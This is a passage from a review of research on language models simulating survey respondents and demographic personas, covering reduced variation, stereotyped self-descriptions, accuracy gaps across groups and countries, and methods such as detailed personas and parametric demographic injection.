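Lee and Jeon recommend examining the training corpus, but post-training may also contribute, since fine-tuning added much more variety to Olmo 3's stories about men than to those about women. Some of the gap may also come from the embeddings, because an embedding model could place texts about Black women closer together than equally varied texts about white men. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoided embeddings by having GPT-4 complete 18 descriptions of situations with a single word or expression. It measured variety by the probability of differentiation, which is the chance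 that two randomly drawn answers differ. The bias was brittle, which is a reason not to rely on embeddings alone. But such short answers leave out plot and theme, so a model could pass this test and still write very similar stories.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. Self-descriptions for non-binary personas were the least varied in meaning, and those for men were among the most varied. Self-descriptions for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were also less varied than those for other racial groups.

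The same groups had the most "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group, here white people or men. Typical examples were "identity" and "gender" for non-binary personas, "faith" for Middle Eastern personas and "resilience" for Black personas. White personas also had clichés, such as "yoga" for women and "beer" for men.

Lutz and colleagues got fewer marked words from all five models when the prompt gave a surname and title instead of a label, or presented the persona's details as answers in an interview. When told to "think of" a Hispanic person, one model wrote 98.8 per cent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. With the interview format, it wrote all of them in English. The persona states its identity in the first person in the interview, so the result fits the idea that first-person prompts draw on better text.

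The benefit of names is less clear. For each group, the researchers collected ten answers for each of ten names, but with a label they collected all 100 answers from the same prompt. Ten different prompts would probably produce more variety than one, whatever the names were. The models also sometimes mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones, which may have made the answers more varied without portraying Black Americans. One model described a Mr Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

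Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, had the least varied self-descriptions and the most marked words, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did best. Five models from three developers are too few to show that size is the cause, but the result suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator.

### Model personas beside real self-descriptions

Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions to compare with the models' output. For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 756 self-descriptions by asking 126 Americans six questions about their character, values and daily lives. In May 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V2.5 answered the same questions while playing personas matched to these people. Some prompts gave only the person's race, and others added age, gender, occupation and other details.

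The people in every racial group mostly used ordinary words such as "work", "people" and "like". The models often used "heritage", "vibrant" and "resilience" for minorities, and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") for Hispanic personas. They still emphasised race when the prompt also gave an occupation and relationship status. They used plainer words, such as "town" and "hiking", for white personas.

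The models' answers were also less varied overall, scoring 1.713 on semantic diversity compared with 1.910 for people. They were more positive too. The average sentiment score was 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for real Hispanic participants. Praise can make a stereotype harder to notice, since few readers will object when someone is described as warm and proud of their roots.

The comparison is not quite even, because the prompts stated each persona's race, while the survey asked people to describe themselves without mentioning race in the questions. Some of the models' emphasis on race probably came from following instructions. Still, anyone who uses persona prompts gives the same sort of instruction, so they are likely to get the same emphasis. Results also vary between studies. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that Sethi and colleagues found no significant linguistic bias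 in model-written personas in 2025.

A model's ratings of a group can show a different bias from its descriptions. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of stereotypes from 193 people and five open models, covering 50 groups defined by combinations of traits. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the cheerful self-descriptions, because a model may write positively as a member of a group but still rate the group poorly. The study did not measure variety in open-ended text, so it is evidence of distorted portrayals but not of flattening.

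*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared answers written by people and models for Bangladeshi personas defined by religion, gender or politics. The human answers scored higher in every category on a scale that includes credibility and empathy. One reason could be that there is less online text about Bangladesh, but the study had no comparison country to test this.

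The later studies provide evidence of flattening and stereotyped portrayals in models released up to 2025. The evidence for misportrayal is older. Lee and Jeon, Lutz and colleagues, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not collect outsiders' imitations, so their results can't establish whether newer models sound more like outsiders than like members.

### Whether simulation wrongs the people it describes

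Wang and colleagues argue that these errors can wrong people as well as spoil data. They draw on the idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their role as sources of knowledge. The philosopher Miranda Fricker set out the idea in a 2007 book.

The argument assumes that members of a group learn things from experience that outsiders often don't know. Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer questions about blindness as a blind person, gets mainly sighted people's ideas, and publishes them as the views of blind people. Blind people then lose some authority over how their lives are described, and their real views become harder to hear. Flattening adds to the harm by hiding disagreements within the group.

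There are precedents for this. Researchers have tested designs on blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people, although someone who has just put on a blindfold does not get around as a blind person does. In debates about autism, parents and carers have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's preference for accommodation and reduced stigma has received less attention.

By this argument, replacing people with language models is most harmful when only members of a group can answer from experience, such as when the question is what it is like to be non-binary. It is less harmful for labelling offensive messages, where Wang and colleagues found little difference between groups and consider simulation acceptable in some cases.

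Much of the argument depends on the models being wrong, since a simulation that matched blind people's answers perfectly would not give readers a false picture. Wang and colleagues think an objection would remain even then, because the people concerned would still have no say. They cite a warning from the legal scholar Katrina Geddes that once it is cheap to predict how people will vote, letting them decide for themselves will seem increasingly expensive. The objection about having no say is strong for a simulated public consultation, where taking part is much of the point, but weaker for a simulated study whose participants would only want their fee.

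The main reply is that simulated people can supplement real ones rather than replace them. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulate-then-validate approach, in which researchers use a model to choose promising hypotheses and then test them on people. Simulated respondents also don't tire of long questionnaires, and some scholars hope to use them to study past populations that left no data. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified for pilot studies, when recruiting people is prohibitively expensive or when the material would distress them. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* counts essentialising identities among the errors researchers make, but it also supports using models as simulation tools if researchers check the output against human data.

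The distinction answers the objection about having no say, provided that the researchers then ask people. It only partly answers the objection about accuracy, because a follow-up study can show that a simulated finding is false but is less likely to uncover something the simulation left out. If every simulated non-binary person complains about pronouns, the researchers may write a questionnaire about pronouns and never learn what else their participants would have brought up.

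*Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) argues that simulated participants reproduce the biases of overrepresented populations, and that AI tools put qualitative methods and research on marginalised groups at a disadvantage. Open interviews at the start of a project would be one safeguard, because they let participants raise subjects that the researchers had not considered and the model had not generated.

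Even then, members may disagree about what makes a portrayal good. Wang and Shi (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, interviewed 12 users of AI companions about characters with racial identities. Some disliked obvious racial signals but still expected the characters to respond in culturally distinctive ways. The users also disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes. A developer who consulted only one or two of them could easily have mistaken a personal preference for the whole group's view.

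## How much variation simulated survey respondents lose

A loss of variation is easier to measure in surveys than in open-ended text because models and people choose from the same options. Surveys also let researchers separate the variation within groups from the differences between their averages. A model can understate the variation within groups while exaggerating the differences between them.

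Suppose two groups of equal size rate a politician from 0 to 100. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Average, group one | Average, group two | Standard deviation within each group | Standard deviation overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 70 | 25 | 32 |
| Model | 20 | 80 | 12 | 32 |

The overall variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages. This is 625 + 400 = 1,025 for the people and 144 + 900 = 1,044 for the model. The totals are almost equal, even though the model's answers have about half the standard deviation within each group and its group averages are 60 points apart instead of 40.

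### An early warning from ChatGPT

Bisbee and co-authors (2024), whose work Li and colleagues later built on, found both errors in the same data. They gave GPT-3.5 the characteristics, including party and ideology, of 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. For each respondent, the model rated groups such as Muslims, liberals and Republicans 30 times on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

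The average simulated ratings all fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but that is a loose standard because one standard deviation is roughly 20 points. The simulated ratings also varied less than human ratings, especially when the groups being rated were racial or religious. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and differences of this kind reached 10 to 20 points.

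These errors could badly mislead someone who uses simulated people to plan a study. Suppose researchers want to show that partisans have become more hostile to the other side since 2012, when they rated their own side an average of 47.4 points higher. In the real data for 2016 and 2020, this gap had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the simulated data, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to:

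(standard deviation ÷ change)²

Going by the simulated figures, a study would need only 33 partisans to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting the change, compared with about 300 going by the real figures. A study of 33 real partisans would detect the real change less than a third of the time.

The simulated data also differed from the human data on which groups hold which views. The researchers used regression to estimate how ratings change with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48 per cent differed significantly from the human ones. Of those, 32 per cent had the opposite sign, so an analyst would have concluded that a group felt warmer when it felt colder. The estimates for ideology were the most accurate, while the influence of party was overstated.

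The exact figures apply only to one model at one time. When the researchers repeated a prompt in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5, the ratings were less extreme than in April.

### Near-unanimity in small groups

Li and colleagues examined much smaller groups. They combined sex, race, education and religion into 395 personas, each matching at least one respondent in the 2020 election survey. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and about policy on unauthorised immigrants. The researchers read the probability of each option from the models, so temperature had no effect.

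One measure of lost variation is the share of subgroups that are nearly unanimous, with more than 95 per cent choosing the same option. On abortion, 40 per cent of subgroups were nearly unanimous in the real survey, compared with 80 per cent in the responses simulated by both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On immigration, the share was 30 per cent in the survey and close to 100 per cent for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

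The survey percentages are probably too high. The 395 subgroups contain 6,475 respondents, an average of about 16 each, and a subgroup with only one respondent is unanimous by definition. The survey's average collision probability on abortion was 0.70 when every subgroup counted equally, but 0.44 when larger subgroups counted for more. GPT-4 is therefore likely to be even further from the public than the gap between 80 and 40 per cent suggests. Similarly, the medium-sized Llama, which was nearly unanimous in 40 per cent of subgroups on abortion, did not necessarily match human variety.

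The models sometimes strongly favoured an answer that was not the most common one in the subgroup they were simulating. On abortion, predicting each subgroup's most common answer would have matched 56 per cent of people, but GPT-4's answers matched only 49 per cent.

### Whether small groups add up to large ones

In a real survey, the answers of all women are the answers of Black women, white women and so on, combined in proportion to their numbers. If g is a large group and s stands for each subgroup within it:

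P(answer | g) = Σ P(s | g) × P(answer | s)

A model's answers may break this rule, because it answers each persona prompt separately. Li and colleagues call adherence to the rule structural consistency. To test it, they asked each question with no persona, then with sex alone, and then with race, education and religion added one at a time. They combined the answers for the detailed personas using the survey's population weights and compared the results with the answers to the simpler prompts.

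On abortion, GPT-4's answers for detailed personas did not add up to its answers for broader groups. With up to three traits in the prompt, it mostly answered that abortion should always be a woman's personal choice, as half of the real respondents did. When the prompt also included religion, it most often answered that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which only 23 per cent of real respondents chose. GPT-4's match rate for women was about 0.5 when the prompt stated only their sex, but about 0.35 when the researchers added up its answers for the four-trait personas.

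More than half of the respondents were Protestant or Catholic, and GPT-4 probably treated these labels as strong signs of opposition to abortion. Such a mistake is worse when a model gives almost all of a subgroup's probability to one option, because misjudging which way the subgroup leans then changes nearly all of its simulated answers.

The totals for immigration were more consistent, apparently because the models gave almost every subgroup the same answer. A model that ignored the persona completely would pass the test. A failure is also hard to interpret. Because the weights come from the survey, a model could be right about every subgroup and still fail because it was wrong about how many women belong to each.

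Li and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the inconsistency to recover some variety by asking about many subgroups and combining the answers, instead of asking about the large group directly. On abortion, though, this method would have represented women's views less accurately.

### Simplified types

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared data generated by 15 models with seven social surveys, including the US Census, the General Social Survey and Britain's Understanding Society, in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*. Four of the surveys follow the same people over time, so the comparison could cover the order of events in a person's life as well as individual answers and the links between them.

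In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), researchers repeatedly resampled the data, tested whether each simulated statistic differed significantly from the real one, and calculated how often the simulation passed. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, reports that pass rates were near zero for the distribution of life-event sequences.

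Xie and colleagues conclude that the models reduce a varied population to a few simplified types. But a pass rate doesn't measure how much variety is missing. The prompts also gave the models little information about each person. Preliminary results suggest that training on relevant data makes the simulated populations more realistic.

If simulated people are types, each person's opinions should also be easier to predict from their other opinions. Barrie and Cerina (2026) tested this in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. One of their measures is the share of variation that a single underlying dimension, such as a left-right scale, can explain. For two standardised questions with a positive correlation r, this share is (1 + r) ÷ 2, so it rises from 65 per cent when r is 0.3 to 90 per cent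 when r is 0.8.

The simulated people's attitudes were much more tightly linked to one another than real people's were. Such a simulation would contain too few people with unusual combinations of views, such as support for both gun control and a ban on abortion.

### Less variation, in roughly the right places

Even when simulated answers vary less than real ones, they can still show which groups vary most. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models World Values Survey profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Each profile covered topics such as work, family, hardship, trust and income. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

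Among the real respondents, satisfaction varied most at the lowest incomes and generally varied less as income rose, except in the top group, where the variation increased. A model could halve the spread in every income group and still preserve this pattern. To check whether models preserved it, Powdthavee divided the standard deviation in each income group by the average for the same model. The last column of the table shows how steeply this relative spread falls with income, with the human figure set to 1.

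| | Average standard deviation within income groups | Reduction (%) | Relative fall with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | – | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56 | 1.6 |

All six models gave answers that varied less than real people's, but the answers still varied more among poorer people, the unemployed, people with less education and people who felt little control over their lives. A researcher could therefore use such a simulation to decide which groups to study more closely, even though it would give a poor estimate of how many people are deeply unhappy.

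Claude and DeepSeek came close to the human slope, but the other four models exaggerated it by roughly 30 to 80 per cent, so "largely preserved" is a generous description for some of the models. None of the six reproduced the full income profile exactly. The models also exaggerated differences in average satisfaction, which rose with each step up the income scale by 0.22 points among people and by 0.24 to 0.28 points in the predictions.

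The instructions probably caused part of the compression. They told each model to answer as the person "would most likely answer", and each model gave only one prediction per profile. Even the best possible predictions would vary too little, because people with identical profiles differ in satisfaction but would all get the same prediction. If the profile explained 16 per cent of the variance, the standard deviation of those predictions would be 40 per cent of the human one (√0.16 = 0.4), which is about what GPT-5.6 Luna kept. Two ordinary statistical methods that Powdthavee trained on the survey also narrowed the spread and kept much of the income pattern.

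In a follow-up experiment with 2,000 of the profiles, Powdthavee removed income, and the pattern in Claude's predictions hardly changed. When only the stated income varied, Claude predicted higher satisfaction for richer people, but the spread of its predictions did not fall steadily as income rose. The wider spread for poorer people therefore seems to come from the other details in their profiles. If so, a prompt that stated only income might not reproduce the pattern, so the result is reassuring mainly for detailed profiles.

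### Why differences between groups grow or disappear

The thermometer ratings and the satisfaction scores both exaggerated differences between groups, but other experiments have found the opposite. Li and colleagues cite Boelaert and co-authors (2025), who found that models' answers differed much less between subpopulations than people's did. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pairs of groups that disagree most in reality also disagree most in simulation. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement were weak or negative for political opinions, moral dilemmas and website ratings. For GPT-4o's website ratings, the correlation was −0.37, so groups with very different tastes tended to get similar answers.

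A model that gives only the most likely answer can produce both results. The table shows the percentage of each group that chooses "yes" on two invented questions.

| | Group one | Group two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, people | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| First question, most likely answer only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second question, people | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Second question, most likely answer only | 100 | 0 | 100 |

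When a simulation counts only each respondent's likelier answer, two groups with the same majority appear identical, and two with different majorities appear to disagree completely. Partisan voting is an example of the second case. Counting only the likelier vote, as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-3, makes each party unanimous even if every simulated member has a 10 per cent chance of voting for the other side.

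*Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of the effects of telling models about a respondent's background, warns that drawing one answer per respondent can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. It found only small differences between groups but notes that other ways of collecting answers might enlarge them.

The immigration question fits the first pattern. Fifty-five per cent of respondents chose a path to citizenship with conditions. All four models that Li and colleagues tested had a match rate of 0.55, about what they would have scored by choosing that option for every respondent. The models' probabilities were already concentrated on one answer, so sampling more answers per persona would not have helped much.

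The traits in the prompt probably matter too. The thermometer prompts stated each person's party and ideology, which are much stronger cues for political questions than age and sex are. So a study that finds exaggerated differences between parties and one that finds blurred differences between age groups can both be right.

### What more detail adds to a persona

Giving a model a fuller description of a person, rather than a short label, did not reliably restore the spread of answers in the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. In three of them, the typical spread was only 49 to 63 per cent of the spread of the human answers, although some of the personas drew on hundreds of earlier survey answers. It was 99 per cent in the fourth, which contained answers that Argyle and colleagues had generated with GPT-3, an early base model.

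Ahn and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation around each question's average the predictions explained. In one dataset, giving GPT-4.1 more information about the person raised this share only slightly, from 0.10 per cent with no information to 2.19 per cent with demographics and 4.44 per cent with a full record of earlier surveys.

People's inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall. In a second dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2 per cent of the variation between them was stable. The simulated answers explained 5.28 per cent of the variation. Most of the stable part reflected views on particular questions, such as a fondness for jazz, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers.

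The models also did not use all the information they were given. Using the same records, a simple statistical method explained 9.00 per cent of the variation in the first dataset, about twice as much as GPT-4.1. However, the statistical method also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, which GPT-4.1 was not given.

Details about a person seem most useful when they relate to the question. On ten questions about support for policies in the second dataset, the simulation recovered differences specific to each question that made up 13.4 per cent of the variation between people. On 29 other questions it recovered only 0.4 per cent, although people's stable differences were about as large as on the first ten. Bisbee and co-authors found that adding age, race and income to a persona hardly improved GPT-3.5's thermometer ratings when the prompt already described the person's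 politics.

More detailed information can produce larger gains. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* reports a 2026 experiment by Park and co-authors in which adding survey and interview material raised accuracy on unseen General Social Survey questions from 60.4 to 72.8 per cent. When real people repeated the survey, 79.5 per cent of their answers matched their earlier ones.

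High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model captures how a person differs from the average. In Ahn and colleagues' first dataset, predicting the average answer for everyone scored 76.9 out of 100, slightly better than the 75.8 GPT-4.1 scored when given full personas. The 12-point gain in the interview experiment is better evidence, because it came from adding information about the person.

### Variety from a longer description

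Detailed personas might still help researchers who only want a wide range of opinions. Yao tested this with seven models and 100 open-ended questions, describing the same 20 invented people at four levels of detail, from one sentence about their occupation to a biography of about 150 words. Another condition used no persona.

In most models, the single sentence about occupation provided most of the extra variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and it reduced variety in three models. Adding education, income, religion and politics then made almost no difference, and adding the full biography after that increased variety modestly. In a small blind comparison, people judged the answers with demographic details broader in 28.6 per cent of cases and the answers with only an occupation broader in 38.1 per cent, but this difference could easily be due to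 chance.

Personas also made the models express fewer opinions, so the gain in variety did not come from longer lists. When Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, biographies still produced significantly more kinds of opinion than no persona in six of the seven models. Methods other than personas added much less variety. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 had a negligible effect, and the occupation sentence increased variety 2.5 times as much as the best of these methods. Yao did not compare the opinions with a human sample, so the extra ones may not be views that real teachers or nurses hold.

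Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that adding detail to persona descriptions makes the personas more alike. They had models answer questions about advertising, websites and lifestyles as different personas, and measured how far apart the models' internal activations were from one persona to another. In one large Qwen model, the average distance fell by about 60 per cent as the descriptions grew from age and gender to five levels of detail.

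This evidence is indirect, because distances inside a network are not differences of opinion. A long description could change the internal numbers with little effect on the answers. A test of marketing predictions gives more practical evidence. Personas with only an age and gender were 61.8 per cent accurate, compared with 52.7 per cent for automatically generated customer profiles and 50.7 per cent for profiles that experts had written for particular brands. But such profiles describe a company's ideal customers, who may differ from the people whose behaviour the model had to predict. Their lower accuracy may therefore come from describing the wrong people rather than from the length of the descriptions.

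In both studies, adding demographic facts one after another was a poor way to increase variety. Long biographies helped somewhat in Yao's experiment but not in the other. Yao's result is more relevant to anyone simulating a discussion because Yao measured the opinions themselves.

### Training demographic information into a model

Developers can simulate a survey respondent by changing the model's parameters instead of describing the person in the prompt. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called PARADE. It gives each demographic value, such as "female" or "rural", its own small set of adjustments to the model. To simulate rural women, the software adds both sets.

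The developers first train a shared set of adjustments on survey questions with random answers, so that the model learns the format without learning anyone's opinions. They then train the demographic sets on real answers, training the sets that describe the same respondent together.

Adding the sets has a basis in probability. If p₀ is the share of everyone who gives an answer, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares among people with each of m traits, the combined share is:

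p(answer) ∝ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ) ÷ p₀^(m − 1)

Suppose a policy is supported by 50 per cent of all people, 60 per cent of women and 60 per cent of rural residents. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 0.72, for support and 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.32, for opposition. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives an estimated 69 per cent support among rural women.

The formula assumes that the traits are independent among people who give the same answer. If rural people tend to be older, age and residence carry some of the same information, and the formula counts that shared information twice. This would exaggerate differences between groups. PARADE learns a weight for each kind of trait, which should reduce the problem.

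The method uses one set of adjustments for each value of a demographic trait, plus one shared set. Eight traits with four values each would therefore require only 33 sets, even though they make 65,536 combinations. The method can also simulate combinations that were absent from its training data. In tests on the World Values Survey, it simulated these almost as well as combinations that were included.

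The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answer distributions as a share of the length of the answer scale. With a small Ministral model, it was 33 per cent with no demographic information, 23 per cent with persona prompts, 21 per cent with the best competing method and 13 per cent with PARADE. PARADE's KL divergence was 52.8 per cent lower than the best competing method's. On a second collection of surveys, a method that writes backstories came closer to the human distributions than PARADE did with the same model.

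The evidence that PARADE restores variety is weaker. Cao and colleagues graph the spread of answers for only two questions, about economic competition and satisfaction with the political system. On both, PARADE came closer to the human spread than several other methods did. The graphs pool people with different profiles, so they don't show whether people with the same profile still disagree.

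## Which groups are simulated more accurately

Simulated respondents vary less than real ones in almost every group, but models make larger errors about some groups than others. A common explanation is that models simulate dominant groups best. This explanation assumes that people in rich Western countries, especially the educated and well-off, write more of the text that models learn from; that models learn common views better than rare ones; and that a model that has learned a group's views will simulate the group accurately.

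None of these is certain. If white Americans rarely mention being white, for example, a model has little to connect with the label, even if it trains on a great deal of their writing. A model could also learn how a group differs from others without using that knowledge in its answers.

### Whose opinions models express by default

Two studies from 2023 did much to spread the claim. Santurkar and co-authors compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. Durmus and co-authors compared models' answers with those of people in different countries and found that they most resembled answers from the US and some European and South American countries.

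Both studies tested models that are now old and looked largely at answers given without a persona prompt. A model with American opinions by default might still answer accurately as an Iraqi when prompted to. Santurkar and co-authors did try steering models toward particular groups, but according to Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, they found a mismatch with all 60 groups that persisted after steering. This supports the claim less strongly than a good match with dominant groups and a poor match with the rest would have.

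### Richer and poorer countries

The best evidence for the claim comes from comparisons between countries. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had nine open models, from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5, answer 160 World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries. Each persona combined a country with two other traits, such as age and income. They measured accuracy as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, so 1 is a perfect match.

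The models were more accurate for Australia, North America and Europe than for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income per person, internet use, innovation and quality of government. The inequalities were similar in a second international survey.

These results fit the premise that dominant groups write more of the training text, but they don't test it directly, because nobody counted how much text came from each country. Rich countries also tend to have more internet users and better-run governments, so the correlations can't show which of the three matters.

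A model whose accuracy varies more across countries can still be more accurate for the worst-simulated country. GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy, with scores ranging from about 0.66 for the worst-simulated country to 0.80 for the best. ChatGLM3-6B's accuracy was more equal across countries, but its scores ranged from only about 0.62 to 0.71.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, also found a regional gap. They had models answer as individual respondents in the International Social Survey Programme. Most models matched 30 to 40 per cent of the respondents' answers exactly, compared with 22 per cent for random guessing. On religion and social inequality, the models were generally less accurate for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania.

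The African result may rest on few people. The main version of the benchmark has 500 respondents per topic, an average of only 17 to 20 per country for these two topics. Each person answered about 50 questions, but many answers from one person provide much less information about a continent than the same number from different people.

### What more text and better prompts change

Jian and colleagues tested more directly whether models simulate a group better after training on more of its writing. They compared a version of Llama 2 with six others that had received further training on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, which supports the premise, but the gains were modest. Accuracy for Arabic-speaking countries rose by about 1.6 per cent on average, ranging from a 1.2 per cent fall in Jordan to a 3.4 per cent rise in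 Morocco. People who share a language don't necessarily share opinions, so text from one Arabic-speaking country may do little to improve accuracy for another.

Changing only the prompt sometimes made a much larger difference. When the survey asked people to choose between freedom and security, 70 per cent of Americans chose freedom and 90 per cent of Jordanians chose security. For Jordanians, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100 per cent when prompted in English, but gave security 79.2 per cent when prompted in Arabic. The model must have learned something about the Jordanian preference, but its answer to the English prompt did not reflect it.

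Across the 27 countries in this test, prompting in the local language usually raised accuracy but did not reliably make it more equal. In four of the eight models, the gains went mostly to particular language groups, so inequality shifted between groups rather than decreasing.

Adding the group's real answers to three related questions, such as the share who considered friends very important, helped more consistently. With one method of choosing those questions, the coefficient of variation of GLM-4-9B's accuracy across countries (the standard deviation divided by the average) fell from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent. But this works only for groups that have already answered surveys.

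### Depression scores by income and race

In a test on mental health, the largest error at first seemed to be for poor people. Keough had four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, answer the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, as people of different races, gender identities, incomes and relationship statuses. The table compares the simulated averages with those from a large US health survey. The error is the simulated average minus the real one, and the last column divides it by the standard deviation of the real scores.

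| Group | Real average | Error, points | Error, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | +4.24 | 1.10 |
| Black | 3.24 | +3.77 | 0.89 |
| Asian | 2.16 | +3.92 | 1.30 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | +3.96 | 0.95 |
| Low income | 4.25 | +5.48 | 1.12 |
| Low income and on Medicaid | 5.52 | +4.21 | 0.75 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | +3.15 | 0.80 |
| High income | 2.23 | +2.75 | 0.89 |

The models greatly overstated depression in every group. The error was especially large for low-income personas, at 5.48 points, but their descriptions also said that they were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Real people on Medicaid have higher depression scores than other poor people. When Keough compared the personas with low-income adults on Medicaid, the error fell to 4.21 points, so part of the original error came from using the wrong comparison group. The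 remaining error was still larger than for middle- and high-income personas, but about the same as for white personas.

The results by race don't favour the dominant group, and the ranking of groups depends on the unit of measurement. White personas had the largest error in points, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Asian personas had the largest error in standard deviations, because real Asian respondents' scores vary the least.

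A simulation can have similar errors for two groups and still miss a real difference between them. Real Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than real white adults, while simulated Black adults scored 0.13 points lower than simulated white adults. The simulated difference is too small to distinguish from zero, so a researcher using the simulated data to study racial disparities would probably conclude that there was no disparity.

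Keough couldn't calculate errors for transgender or multiracial personas because no suitable national benchmark exists. Any ranking by accuracy leaves out groups like these, and some of them could be among the worst simulated.

### Why religion causes larger losses than gender

*SimBench* compares how well models predict the answers of a whole population and of particular groups within it. Its score is based on total variation distance:

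score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from human answers ÷ even split's distance from human answers)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even split between the options scores 0. The benchmark averages the even split's distance from people's answers across all the questions in a dataset, because the formula would fail on a question where people were evenly split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

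The table shows how much the scores of five leading models changed, on average, when the prompt named a group instead of the general population. The questions were the same in both cases.

| Characteristic in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.2 |
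| Employment | −3.0 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Marital status | −1.8 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The losses are probably close to the largest that researchers would see, because the benchmark uses the questions on which groups differed the most. The table also compares characteristics rather than dominant groups with others, so it doesn't show, for example, whether models simulate people who pray every day less accurately than people who never pray.

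The pattern may arise because models change their answers too little when the prompt names a group. A model that ignored gender would then lose little accuracy, because men and women answer most survey questions similarly. In World Values Survey data, Jian and colleagues found that gender made less difference to people's answers than age, education or income did. Models could also lose accuracy by reacting too strongly, as GPT-4 apparently did when a persona's religion changed its answers about abortion. Both errors lower the score, so researchers can't tell from the score alone which one a model made.

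### Groups that break the rule

Models simulated women slightly more accurately than men on two *SocioBench* topics, citizenship and family roles. On citizenship, they matched 43.0 per cent of women's answers and 41.9 per cent of men's. They also simulated people over 55 more accurately than some younger groups on the role of government and social networks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training text may connect women and older people more clearly with these topics, but they didn't examine the text.

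These differences are small compared with those between topics. GPT-4o, for example, matched 44.3 per cent of answers on citizenship but 35.3 per cent on health. Even so, if dominant groups always had an advantage, it would be odd for men to be simulated less accurately on questions about citizenship.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer exception when it compared six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. Participants rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. European Americans said they would more strongly express "disengaging" emotions, such as pride and anger, which assert a person's independence, while Latin Americans said this of "engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, which connect people with one another.

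All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly for both groups, which was right for the Latin American personas and wrong for the European American one. The European American answers were also the least varied, with 2.79 effective categories. This was 56 per cent of the human figure of 4.94, compared with 63 per cent for Mexican personas and 61 per cent for Chilean ones.

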